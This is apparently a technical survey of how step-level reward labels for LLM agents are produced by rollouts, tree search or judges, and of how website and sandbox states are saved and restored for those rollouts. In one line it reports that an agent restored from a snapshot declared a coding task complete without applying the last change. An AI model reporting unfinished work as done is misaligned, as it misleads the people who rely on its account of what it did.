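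Xi and colleagues motivate the second term with an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it needs, but the step is necessary. A correct action value would already be high for that click, so the example is weak support for adding a second term. The term also adds no new information, because a model that predicted every action value perfectly would also get every difference right. It can still help an imperfect model by penalizing errors between neighboring steps more heavily, and performance did drop when they removed it.

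Their labels don't come from rollouts launched at each step. The agent plays 16 complete runs per task, and a technique called generalized advantage estimation combines each run's outcome with the PRM's own current predictions for the later steps. Let Mₜ be the prediction for step t, R the outcome of the run and T its last step. Leaving out further discounting, and using R in place of the prediction at the last step, the formulas reduce to

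label of step t = (1 − λ)(Mₜ + λMₜ₊₁ + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹M_T₋₁) + λᵀ⁻ᵗR

With λ at 1, each step's label is the outcome of its run. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In a six-step WebShop run, the real outcome then has 77% of the weight in the first step's label, and the PRM's predictions have the rest. In a 20-step run of BabyAI, a game in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, the outcome has 38%. Using predictions reduces the noise from any single run, but the PRM's early mistakes also affect its later training labels.

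On WebShop, a Qwen2.5-3B agent trained only to imitate experts succeeded 46.0% of the time. Using the resulting PRM to choose among many candidate actions at each step raised the success rate to 76.0%. The same search reached 54.5% with a model trained by labeling every step with its run's outcome.

Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with Monte Carlo ones. To make the Monte Carlo labels, they took one run per task, launched 16 rollouts after every step, and labeled the step good if any of them succeeded. This required generating 1.9 times as many tokens as their own method on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels reached 70.5% in the same WebShop search, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on their own labels, and it scored 1.5 points lower on BabyAI.

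The saving in tokens is convincing, but the comparison does little to show how accurate rollout labels can be. The "any success" rule is very lenient with 16 rollouts. The Monte Carlo data also came from one starting run per task, while the other method used 16. The experiment did not test soft labels on fewer steps from more runs, which would have been the stronger alternative.

*Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, still includes IPR and this AgentPRM among its baselines. It trains AgentPRM on logged runs, which is possible because AgentPRM never returns to an intermediate state.

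### Search trees

A tree search does return to intermediate states, and it decides as it goes which ones deserve more rollouts. In one early pipeline, *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, the search gives each step an action value, and a second language model learns from the resulting preferences and then guides the agent's choices. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained a more general reward model on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text-based game of science experiments. A quarter of the expert runs taught LLaMA-3-8B the basics by imitation. For the remaining tasks, this agent built one search tree each by repeating the following 40 times:

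1. Start from the beginning of the task and move down the tree to a state with no continuations yet. At each fork, choose the branch with the highest sum of its value so far and a bonus for having few visits.
2. Sample five actions from that state and merge identical ones.
3. Play one rollout to the end after each distinct action, always taking the agent's most likely response.
4. Average the outcomes into the values of all the earlier states on the path.

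Xia and colleagues then drop states with fewer than three visits and train an 8B reward model to predict the values of the rest.

These values only approximate the success rates of the agent that ran the rollouts. The search returns more often to branches that have done well, so those branches count for more than they would in the agent's ordinary play. Merging identical actions also changes the weighting. If four of the five samples are the same click, that click counts once, the same as the fifth sample. Neither distortion necessarily harms a model that only has to rank candidates, but the values should not be read as probabilities of success.

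Xia and colleagues used the reward model to select among an agent's attempts and left the agent unchanged. They tested the reward model on nine kinds of task, six of which it had not seen in training. An ordinary LLaMA-3-8B agent averaged 52.7 with one attempt per task and 61.5 when the reward model chose among five. The extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because choosing with a reward model trained only on whole-run outcomes averaged just 54.7 with the same number of attempts. Choosing step by step among partial runs did a little better, at 63.3, but it requires several live copies of the environment while the agent is in use, which a real online shop doesn't provide.

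The same reward model helped the much larger LLaMA-3-70B agent more, raising its score by 12.6 points, even though all the training states came from the 8B agent. But using the reward model to choose among five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 80.0 to 48.3 on ToolQuery, where the agent looks up information about weather, films and academic papers. That agent's average over all nine tasks still rose by 7.2 points.

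### Three continuations and a plus sign

*AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also describes its labeling as Monte Carlo tree search, but it builds no tree and does not choose where to search, so it works much more like *Math-Shepherd*. For each step of a run, LLaMA-3.1-8B generates up to three continuations, and the step is labeled positive if any of them succeeds. The procedure stops at the first success, which saves rollouts without changing the label.

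The labels are used to train a process reward model (PRM), which then selects the agent's training data. The agent writes four complete solutions to each task, and the PRM scores every step of each. A step judged good adds its probability to the solution's score, and a step judged bad subtracts it. The agent then learns to imitate the solution with the highest average score. After five rounds of this, the agent succeeded on 52.67% of WebShop tasks and 40.88% of ALFWorld tasks.

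The best competing methods reached 40.67% and 34.08%, but they only prompted the model or let it reflect on earlier attempts, without training it. Any reasonable fine-tuning would probably have produced some of the improvement. A fairer test would have included a second agent trained on solutions that passed the outcome check, without step labels. The experiment shows that the whole pipeline works, but not how much the step labels contributed.

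Deng and colleagues also varied the number of continuations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy was 32% with one continuation per step, 39% with three, 41% with five, and 42% with seven or nine. They conclude that three are nearly enough. With 100 test questions, the differences between three and nine continuations are too small to interpret. Since the "any success" rule changes meaning as continuations are added, the plateau also doesn't show that three are enough to estimate a success rate well.

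### Fewer branches on harder tasks

WebShop runs are short, and its pages load instantly. Agents that search the live web or repair software have longer runs and slower steps, and 2026 systems for them tend to run rollouts only at selected points. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, consider IPR's sampling at every step to require too much computation on complex tasks. They start from failed runs of an 8B agent that searches the web, handles files and calls other tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model from 2025, proposes five alternatives to the action at each step and scores all six against a written rubric. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

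The 8B agent then continues the task from each promising alternative action. If it reaches the right answer, that alternative and the original action become a DPO pair. Having the 8B agent continue is important because an excellent first action by Claude is of little use if the agent can't follow it up.

On 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require tools, the trained agent answered 49.5% correctly, compared with about 36% for the agent it started from. The other training methods scored at least five points below the new method, which supervised only 16% of the steps.

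Li and colleagues' term "verified" is too strong for these steps, because each pair is based on one failure and one success. An alternative that is no better than the original action but has a 40% chance of success would pass the test 40% of the time. The rubric removes some of these cases, and on average the pairs should still favor the better action. Part of the improvement may also come from imitating a stronger model, because all the preferred actions come from Claude.

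*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to software repair without using a stronger model. Its agent, Qwen3-14B, works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a code repository. After each ordinary run, the system picks up to four steps where the agent was uncertain, favoring those that edit files. It restores the sandbox to its state before each of these steps, then has the agent try a different action and continue to the end. The reward for the original step is the difference between the two outcomes, so a step in a successful run gets no credit if the alternative also passes the tests.

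A single difference of this kind is extremely noisy, since it can only be −1, 0 or 1, but it still improved training. The agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained on final outcomes for the same length of time on the same hardware. This is one of the few comparisons that count the extra rollouts as part of the compute used by the method that needs them. The result applies to tasks that give consistent outcomes when repeated, because the team had filtered the others out of the training set.

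*TSR* (2026) provides further support with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One version of its training procedure scores partial runs by playing them to the end and using only the final task reward. *TSR* reports a substantial improvement from this method, which requires more rollouts.

### Judges in place of rollouts

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, developers have mostly used models to judge steps instead of rollouts. *PRO-CUA* (2026) samples several candidate actions for a recorded screen without executing them, to avoid the overhead of browser interaction during training. A PRM takes the task, the earlier actions, an annotated screenshot and the proposed action as input, reasons about them, and outputs a yes-or-no verdict that serves as the reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) instead trains a model to classify every step after the run ends, using a timeline of the whole trajectory.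 The other step-level reward models for computer use that *SeekJudge* surveys are also critics or judges.

The obvious reason to use a judge instead of rollouts is that rollouts take more computation. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on machine-learning projects with many tool calls, treats rollouts to the end of a task as the ideal way to value a step but drops them as impractical. It found that even rollouts of three to five steps took too much computation across its many tasks and trials. A judge only has to read the step once, but if it scores an action that was never executed, it has to predict the consequences that a rollout would have shown.

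Xia and colleagues made one direct comparison of the two approaches, using pairs of states that differed clearly in how much of the task was complete. They measured how often each reward model ranked the more advanced state higher. On a maze game, their rollout-trained model was right 94.7% of the time, against 65.8% for a prompted judge. It was also more accurate on three of the other five unseen tasks. On ToolQuery, however, the judge was right 81.4% of the time and the rollout-trained model 72.9%. The judge was another 8B model from 2024, and it was given both states side by side, while the rollout-trained model scored each one separately. A current frontier model would be a much stronger judge, so these results probably understate how accurate judges can now be.

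## Returning a browser and its website to an earlier state

A rollout has to start from the live state just after a step, whereas a judge can score the step from a recording. Restoring that live state on a website is difficult because the browser holds part of it and the site's server holds another part, and the URL identifies only a little of either.

### What makes up the state of a web task

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a search system for web agents, divides a website's state into a temporary part, which includes page elements, scroll position and open tabs, and a persistent part, which includes the server's data, cookies and the browser's local storage. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which builds synthetic websites for training agents, instead lists the current page, the database, the session and the history of actions.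 The table below combines the two lists and adds the clock, the simulated user that some tasks include, and the agent's context. The last column gives the result of the simplest attempt at a restore, reopening the page's address.

| Part of the state | Where it is | After reopening the page's address |
|---|---|---|
| Current page | Browser and server | Usually comes back |
| Scroll position, open menus, typed text | Browser | Usually lost |
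| Other open tabs | Browser | As they are now |
| Cookies, including the login | Browser | As they are now |
| Local storage | Browser | As it is now |
| Server session, often with the cart | Server | As it is now |
| Database of orders, stock, accounts and messages | Server | As it is now |
| Clock | Browser and server | Has moved on |
| Conversation with a simulated user | Program that plays the user | As it is now |
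| Agent context | Text sent to the model | Unaffected; easy to copy exactly |

Some of these parts only work together. A cookie is a short text that the site stores in the browser, which sends it back with each request. The server often uses it to look up a session, its record of who has logged in. An old cookie is useless if the server has since deleted that session. Time matters too, because a login can expire while a saved state sits on disk, and "delivery by tomorrow" refers to a different date a day later.

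Most steps change very little of the state that has to be restored. Zhang and colleagues looked at 1,800 successful runs on their synthetic sites and found that only a few events, such as adding a product to the cart, submitting an order or updating a profile, made lasting changes. The other steps were mostly navigation, scrolling and typing. A careless restore will therefore often work, so the cases where it fails are easy to miss.

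### When a restored state is good enough

Let s be the original state and ŝ the restored one. The restore is faithful if, for every action a that the agent might take,

P(next state | ŝ, a) = P(next state | s, a)

apart from differences that can never affect what happens later. A new session token does no harm if the server treats it exactly like the old one, so the two states needn't match byte for byte. They also needn't lead to the same next page every time. If a search on the original site times out once in twenty tries, it should time out once in twenty tries after the restore.

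For a single step label, a weaker condition is enough: rollouts from the restored state ŝ must succeed as often as rollouts from the original state s. But testing this directly would require many rollouts from s, which can't be run without a faithful restore. In practice, engineers check the parts of the state instead.

Suppose the agent has put the right blackout shades in the cart, and a script labels this step by running eight rollouts in sequence on the same shop site. Before each rollout, the script reopens the cart page and gives the model the same agent context, but it does not reset the server. In the first rollout, the model checks out, so the server empties the cart and adds a row to its order table. The second rollout then starts with a context in which the shades are in the cart and a page that shows an empty cart. The model might add the shades again, or it might treat the purchase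 as complete. Either way, the rollout does not start from the state that the label is supposed to describe.

The leftover order also makes the outcome check unreliable. If the check only looks for an order of the right shades on the account, every rollout after the first success passes, even one that buys nothing. Eight rollouts then give an average label of 0.58 when the true success rate is 0.2, and 0.88 when it is 0.5. If the check requires exactly one order, a model that buys the right shades every time gets a label of 1/8, because the table holds too many orders from the second rollout on. Running more rollouts makes both errors larger. The errors also carry over to other steps, because an action the script labels later starts with the earlier action's orders already in the table.

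### Replaying the recorded actions

The most common way back is replay. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used it to search on WebArena and VisualWebArena. These two benchmarks run working imitations of popular websites, including a shop and a forum, on the researchers' own servers. The search tries several actions from one page, asks a model to score the pages they lead to, and often has to return to a page it left earlier. The browser's back button isn't reliable enough for this because it can discard the scroll position and any text already typed. Koh and colleagues do the following instead:

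1. Record every action on the way to each state.
2. To return to a state, reset the environment to the start of the task.
3. Execute the recorded actions again in the same order. The model doesn't have to choose them a second time.
4. Try a new action from the page that results.

Replay doesn't require access to the server's internals. It also restores things a database copy doesn't contain, such as a half-completed form or an open menu. But each return to a state requires repeating every action that led to it. Koh and colleagues found this slow enough that they delayed scoring each new page until the search was due to visit it anyway.

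Replaying recorded actions restores an earlier state only if the site is deterministic, as WebShop is, and the reset undoes everything those actions changed. If the reset only reopens the browser at the start page, replaying "add to cart" puts a second copy of the product in the cart. Koh and colleagues warn that an order on a real shopping site is hard to undo, and suggest using a classifier or fixed rules to prevent the search from taking such actions. This is sensible for a search, which can delay buying until it has chosen a product, but it doesn't help with labeling steps, because every successful rollout of a shopping task ends in a purchase.

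Comparing a replay with the original run can show whether the replay has gone wrong. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, describe a common interface to several web benchmarks, with a tool that reruns a recorded run and shows how the model's input differs from the original. They built it to detect changes in live websites. Two runs can diverge quickly after an early difference, so the first few steps are usually the most informative.

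In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler method on live websites. They record the page address at each step and reopen an earlier one when the agent decides to go back. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, this raised full success on the WebVoyager benchmark to 44.3%, from 38.1% for an agent with only the ordinary back action. The method works for navigation because the agent can look at the reopened page and adapt to any differences. Those differences are more of a problem for step labels, because a rollout from a slightly different state measures the value of that state instead of the original. Zhang and colleagues also note that going back may be impossible after an irreversible change.

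### Checkpoints and trial replays

WebOperator shortens replay and checks it along the way. Dihan and colleagues mark a state as a checkpoint if its address differs from the previous state's and refreshing the page doesn't change what the agent sees. To return to a state, the system opens the address of the nearest checkpoint and repeats only the actions that came after it. Suppose the agent searched, opened a product, scrolled down and typed a width into a box. Full replay would repeat all four actions from the start page, while WebOperator can open the product's address and repeat only the scrolling and typing.

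It first replays the recorded actions in a second browser tab. Before each action, it compares the page in that tab with the page it originally saw at that point. If they don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab as it was. If every page matches, the rebuilt state becomes the current one.

An exact comparison would fail on almost any modern page, where advertisements and counters change constantly. WebOperator therefore compares accessibility trees, which are the structured descriptions of a page that browsers provide for screen readers. It looks for the element that the next action uses, such as the width box, and makes three checks:

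- An element with the same identifier is still on the page.
- Its role, label, value and other attributes, such as whether it is enabled, are equivalent to the recorded ones.
- Its surroundings in the tree still match: the elements inside it, those that enclose it, and their other children.

The stored pages, which Dihan and colleagues call "snapshots", record only what the agent could see. They can reveal that a replay has failed, but they can't be loaded to restore the state. They also omit any server data that the page doesn't display, so if an earlier rollout has left an order in the database, a product page can pass all three checks even though the site is in the wrong state for the next rollout.

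The second tab also shares its login and server with the first, so a trial replay is harmless only if the repeated actions change nothing lasting. WebOperator uses two rules to find actions that make lasting changes. Before an action runs, WebOperator flags it if it is a button click or a press of the Enter key, unless the button has a label such as "search" or "back". After the action, it checks which requests the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. On WebArena, only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance counted as changing anything under the second rule. That rule is also approximate, because some sites send ordinary searches as POST requests.

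After WebOperator confirms a lasting change, it discards all earlier states and continues its search from the current one. It can therefore return to the middle of a task, but no further back than the last lasting change. This seriously limits labeling. The first rollout that buys the shades makes the starting point unreachable, so a shopping step would get one rollout instead of eight. Tasks that only involve looking things up don't have this problem.

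Dihan and colleagues tested the parts of the system with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 155 WebArena tasks. Adding a basic tree search to an agent that already chose among several actions lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%. Adding checkpoints and the handling of lasting changes left it at 51.6%, a better rule for choosing actions raised it to 58.7%, and the trial replays then raised it to 60.0%. That last gain is only two tasks, so it is weak evidence that checking replays helps a search. Labeling probably benefits more, because a rollout from the wrong page adds a misleading result to the average, while a search that lands on the wrong page can still recover. On sites that change constantly, Dihan and colleagues expect that every trial replay may fail, which would leave the agent unable to go back.

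### Resetting the whole server

Researchers who run the website themselves can undo purchases. WebArena's sites run in Docker containers, which package a program with its files and settings. BrowserGym can restore these containers to their initial state, so any profile text that one agent edited is gone before the next agent starts.

This restores the order table, but only to its starting state. Labeling the tenth step of a run would take a container reset and ten replayed actions for each rollout, unless the engineers can save the running containers or virtual machines partway through. It would also take far more resets than the benchmark was designed for. BrowserGym runs all 812 tasks of an evaluation on the same servers and resets them before evaluating the next agent.

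Even in ordinary evaluations, one WebArena task can change shared data that another depends on, so the benchmark specifies a partial order for running them. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that these dependencies limit them to two to four tasks at a time, whereas without them they can run up to 20 in parallel on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large server. Running eight rollouts of one task at once would require eight separate sets of containers.

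### Rebuilt and synthetic websites

A newer approach is to build websites that are easy to reset. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds real websites using coding agents and human reviewers. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses a coding agent to rebuild sites from screenshots, at an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to explore and rebuild each site and another to check the result. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines recordings of real sites with invented sites.

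| Collection | Size | Where the site keeps its data | What a reset restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebHarbor* | 153 sites | Database in a single file | The starting database, byte for byte |
| Chae and colleagues | 149 sites | Database behind a rebuilt server | The starting data, by script |
| Xie and colleagues | 244 sites | Local database | The fixed starting data |
| Kar and colleagues, invented sites | 2,810 sites | The browser's local storage | The site as first opened |
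| Kar and colleagues, recorded sites | About 15,600 recordings | Nowhere; a recording supplies the responses | The start of the recording |

All of these resets return to the start of a task. To label a step in the middle, engineers would still have to replay the recorded actions before it, but they could do so on a fast site that they fully control.

*WebHarbor* describes the resets of older self-hosted benchmarks such as WebArena as burdensome. Its own resets take 6.7 seconds on average, and nine out of ten finish within 9 seconds, including data transfer and sandbox management. Kar and colleagues report only 50 to 150 milliseconds for setting up or resetting an invented site. Those sites consist of fixed files with no server-side program, and scripts in the page save data such as the cart's contents in the browser. Replaying actions is also faster, because each one takes 50 to 150 milliseconds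 instead of about 1.5 seconds.

The recorded sites are less suitable for rollouts. Kar and colleagues save the responses that a real site sends while an agent visits it, then use them to answer the same requests later. Timestamps and session tokens change with every visit, so automatically written rules remove them before a response is looked up. A rollout that takes a different route may request a page that the recording doesn't contain. The rollout can then fail even if the step was good, which biases the labels toward the route that the recording agent took. Recordings also can't handle tasks that change data, such as placing an order, which is partly why Kar and colleagues built the invented sites.

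Even resetting a website to its starting state can change its data. Chae and colleagues had people check a sample of their tasks and found that the automatic outcome check was correct for only 76% of them. The most common cause of error was a database reset that didn't preserve the random seeds used to fill the site with data. For example, one task asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and the check looks for a stored name and price. If a reset fills the site with different apartments, an agent that finds the cheapest one fails the check. Chae and colleagues could detect and fix these errors by rerunning the program that produces the expected answer.

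Every copy used for rollouts must fill its database from the same seed. A seed that controls later events, such as random delays or stock changes, should usually differ between copies to keep the rollouts independent. Tasks that depend on relative dates also need a fixed reference date, as the instructions for building *WebHarbor* sites specify.

### What the rebuilt sites give up

Rebuilt sites are less realistic than live ones. *WebHarbor* replaces interactive maps and live tickers with approximations or still images. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on its rebuilt sites than on the live versions in WebVoyager, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer outdated tasks and blocked visits. Whatever the reason, labels from rebuilt sites may overstate the chance of success on a live site. The four agents ranked in the same order on both, which is encouraging, but it is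 weak evidence that individual clicks would too.

A copied website can look like the original and still not work properly. Human judges compared copies of 14 pages from five websites without knowing which system had made each copy. They preferred *WebAnything* to *WebHarbor* on 12 pages and called the other two ties. But *WebHarbor* passed 23 of 30 tests of functions such as searching and submitting forms on the same websites, while *WebAnything* passed 19. Step labels depend more on working functions than on appearance. If the size menu on a copied product page does nothing, every rollout that needs it fails, and good steps leading to that page get poor labels. This problem can be widespread in synthetic sites. In the 500 that Zhang and colleagues generated for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, 48.6% of tasks were feasible before automatic repair and 94.8% afterwards.

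But live sites have problems too. In the *WebHarbor* experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another benchmark on live websites, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the WebVoyager tasks outdated. Training on copies also seems to transfer well. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained on *WebHarbor* succeeded on 81.2% of WebVoyager tasks and 70.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 74.1% and 67.0% for an agent that started from the same model and trained on live sites. The size of the lead is uncertain because Wang and colleagues trained only one model of their own and took the live-trained agent's scores from its developers. Still, given this result, the loss of realism is unlikely to ruin training.

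### Saving a rebuilt site in the middle of a task

Some of these designs would make it fairly easy to save a state partway through. On the invented sites of Kar and colleagues, all the data is in the browser, so a copy of the browser's storage and the current address should bring back nearly everything except typed text and other temporary details of the page. Zhang and colleagues run each synthetic site as a simulator whose whole state consists of the page, the database, the session and the action history, so copying those four records at any step should be enough to return to that step.

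Their simulator also marks the actions that can make lasting changes and lists which database fields each one may read and write, so engineers would know when the database had changed. When the agent takes a marked action, such as submitting an order, a constrained program proposes the change, and the simulator accepts it only if it passes a set of checks. Because the program can use a generative model, the same action might produce slightly different records in two copies. These differences don't violate the fidelity condition as long as the original state would have produced the same range of results.

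On *WebHarbor*, the database is a single file, which the software already saves before and after each run to find out what the agent changed. Saving it at every step would be a small addition, but the file doesn't hold the whole state. When Xie and colleagues restarted *WebHarbor*'s copy of the Apple store, the products were still in the shopping bag but the login no longer worked. Rollouts from a saved copy of the file could therefore start with the right products in the bag but the user logged out.

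## Saving and forking sandboxes, databases and remote services

A copied database file misses anything that exists only in a running program's memory, such as some logins. The same problem arises when agents edit files, install packages and start servers in a sandbox, which may be a whole isolated machine. If engineers can save the whole sandbox partway through a task, they can return to that point without replaying the recorded actions. But most common tools save only part of the sandbox.

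### What each method saves

The times below come from *DeltaBox* (2026), in which Dong, Du and colleagues compared existing methods with their own faster sandbox. The last row gives their measurements of E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandbox systems built on virtual machines, and the other rows are mostly rough ranges.

| Method | What it saves | What it misses | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
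| Git | Source files under version control | Other files, running programs | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copy of a folder | Files in the folder | Files elsewhere, running programs | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Docker commit | Files changed inside the container | Attached storage, running programs | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Copy-on-write disk snapshot | All files on the disk | Running programs | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
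| Process checkpoint (CRIU) | Memory and threads of running programs | Contents of most files | 0.1–1 s | About 0.1 s |
| Virtual machine's memory | All running programs and the operating system | The disk | 0.2–2 s | 0.1–0.7 s |
| Virtual machine with its disk | Everything inside the machine | Services outside it | 0.8–1.1 s | 0.4–0.6 s |

Coding agents often use Git because it already tracks the source code, but it doesn't undo a rollout's changes to a database stored elsewhere on the disk. Docker's "commit" command covers more files, but Docker warns that it omits mounted volumes, which are storage attached to the container from outside. Databases usually keep their data on such a volume, so a commit may save a shop's program but not its orders.

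*Copy-on-write* makes disk snapshots fast. Two copies share the same data until one of them changes a block, and then the system copies only that block. The same technique works for memory, and the fastest methods below all depend on it.

CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace, is a Linux tool that writes a running program's memory, threads and list of open files to disk, then rebuilds the program from that record. According to CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed*, it can't save a program that has a debugger attached, and most hardware devices also prevent saving if the program is using them. It also can't restore a graphical program if the display server that manages its windows is outside the checkpoint, so engineers who want to save a browser this way have to run the display server in the browser's container.

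A virtual machine avoids most of these gaps because the snapshot includes the operating system. E2B and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use Firecracker, an open-source program for running small virtual machines. AWS's *Working with snapshots* says its snapshots capture process memory, the disk, network connections and open files, among other things. E2B also offers a cheaper snapshot of the files alone. According to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, a machine restored from one reboots from its disk and loses all running programs.

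For step labels, the most useful feature is being able to start many sandboxes from one snapshot while the original keeps running, which E2B supports. But the copies can share values that should differ, and AWS gives guidance on keeping such values unique when several machines use the same snapshot. For example, if the shop's server seeded its random-number generator before the snapshot, all eight copies may produce the same "random" delays and stock changes, so the rollouts would not be independent.

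### Progress that Git doesn't record

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested how much the choice of method matters for coding agents. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the study. Their repair task stored part of the agent's progress in a SQLite database file outside the code repository, and the outcome check needed that database.

They saved the sandbox partway through the task and gave new agents 200,000 tokens each to finish it. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model. Agents starting from the full snapshot solved the task in four of five runs, using 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. Agents starting from a clean restart solved it in none of five runs, as did those whose restart included the source changes recorded by Git. In the one failed run from a snapshot, the database was present, but the agent declared the task complete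 without applying the last change.

Graviet and Shah designed this task to need state outside the repository, so the result doesn't show how often real tasks need it. On a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, agents that started from the Git changes or from replayed commands succeeded in all four runs, while those that started from full snapshots often ran out of tokens.

Full snapshots also did badly in the study's main comparison, which ran each method five times on each of five Terminal-Bench tasks, with a million tokens per run. One method used the tokens for three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, then restored up to two promising snapshots from it and started a new agent in each. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, and branching from snapshots succeeded in 6.

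One reason is that the new agents received the machine but not the earlier agent's context, so they had to work out again how the repository was organized and what that agent had been trying to do. One of them used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11. The first attempt and its successors also had to share one token budget, and the rules for picping promising snapshots were crude.

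This comparison is weak evidence against using snapshots for step labels. A labeling system restores the agent's context along with the environment state, so its rollouts don't have to rediscover the task. Graviet and Shah also found that new agents tended to keep building on a predecessor's mistakes. That wastes tokens in a search, but a step should get a low label if agents rarely recover from it. The comparison does show what goes wrong if engineers restore the machine without the transcript, since the label then measures how well a new agent would do.

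### Files and memory at the same moment

A method that saves both files and memory can still fail if it saves them at different times. Suppose a script saves the memory of the shop's server while the blackout shades are in the cart, then copies the disk a second later, after the order has gone through. The restored server has an open cart in memory and a completed order on disk, so the rollouts measure the value of a state that the agent could never have reached.

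Dong and colleagues describe what happens when a system restores only the files or only the running program. If it restores only the files, the program's memory still holds contents that are no longer on the disk. If it restores only the program, the program works on files that have changed since it last read them.

Some mismatches are easy to notice. CRIU's *Advanced usage* strongly discourages leaving a program running after a checkpoint unless the user understands the risks. If the program later deletes a file that it had open at the checkpoint, the restore fails. CRIU's advice is to take a snapshot of the file system with the checkpoint and put it back before restoring the program. The mismatch in the shop is more dangerous for labels because it may produce no error.

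The remedy is to pause the agent's environment briefly while saving it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that freezes every process in the sandbox, saves the memory with CRIU, takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files, and only then lets the processes continue. It also waits for any tool call in progress to finish. DeltaBox likewise waits until the program that carries out the agent's actions has finished its current action and is idle.

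### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

DeltaBox is fast because a typical step leaves most of the sandbox unchanged. Dong and colleagues found that, in searches on software-repair tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

For files, DeltaBox modifies Linux's overlay file system, which presents a stack of layers as one folder. Only the top layer is writable. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the edited version goes into the top one and the original stays as it was. Ordinary Linux fixes the stack when it attaches the folder, so changing the layers means closing every open file. DeltaBox can change them while programs are running:

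1. To save the files, it makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it.
2. To restore them, it switches back to the recorded stack and adds a new empty layer on top.

The switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds during a restore, no matter how far back the saved state is. Another copy-on-write mechanism avoids copying a whole file for a small edit.

To save running programs, DeltaBox uses *fork*, a standard Linux operation that copies a process. The original and the copy share memory until one of them writes to it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the process that carries out the agent's actions and keeps the copy frozen as a template. To return to that point, it forks the template and lets the new copy run. CRIU also writes the process to disk in the background, so DeltaBox can discard templates when memory runs short. Connections to the language model stay in a separate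 process because a forked copy can't safely share them.

DeltaBox takes 10.83 ms on average to save a checkpoint. It does so while the agent waits for the model's next response, so checkpointing adds no delay. A restore takes 1.86 ms on average, or 9.29 ms if DeltaBox has discarded the template and must use CRIU's copy.

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
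| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, hidden behind the model | 1.86 ms |

Dong and colleagues then replayed 12 recorded tree searches on all three systems. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time on the two virtual-machine sandboxes and 1–2% on DeltaBox. The hosted version of E2B may be even slower, since E2B says pausing a sandbox takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory.

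### What the fast restores leave out

DeltaBox is fast partly because it saves less than E2B and CubeSandbox, which copy a whole virtual machine for each branch. DeltaBox runs many branches inside one machine and gives each its own processes and its own view of the task's repository. All branches share the operating system's kernel and any files outside the repository. The database in Graviet and Shah's task was outside the repository, so DeltaBox would not save it unless engineers moved it into the folder DeltaBox manages or expanded that folder to include it.

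The 1.86 ms restore also works only if the process has a single thread and no child processes at the checkpoint. Otherwise DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy. A browser runs many processes at once, so a web agent wouldn't get the fast restore. Its restores would probably also take longer than the 9.29 ms that Dong and colleagues measured on much simpler programs.

The benefit also depends on how long the model takes to respond. The searches averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores each, which adds up to roughly 40 seconds on E2B. This was 41.5% of the total search time, so the model calls and actions must have taken only about a minute. With slower models, snapshots take up a much smaller share of the time. Guo and colleagues found that Planarian took snapshots ten times faster than a system that saved everything each time, but completed a tree search only about 9% sooner. The model calls were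 long enough that most of the slower system's snapshot work could run during them.

Labeling steps depends on fast restores even less than tree search does, because each restore is followed by a rollout of the rest of the task, while a tree search may restore a state just to try one more action. Labeling one step with eight rollouts takes one snapshot and eight restores, or about 4.5 seconds on E2B if they run one after another. If each rollout lasts a minute, that adds less than 1% to the total rollout time.

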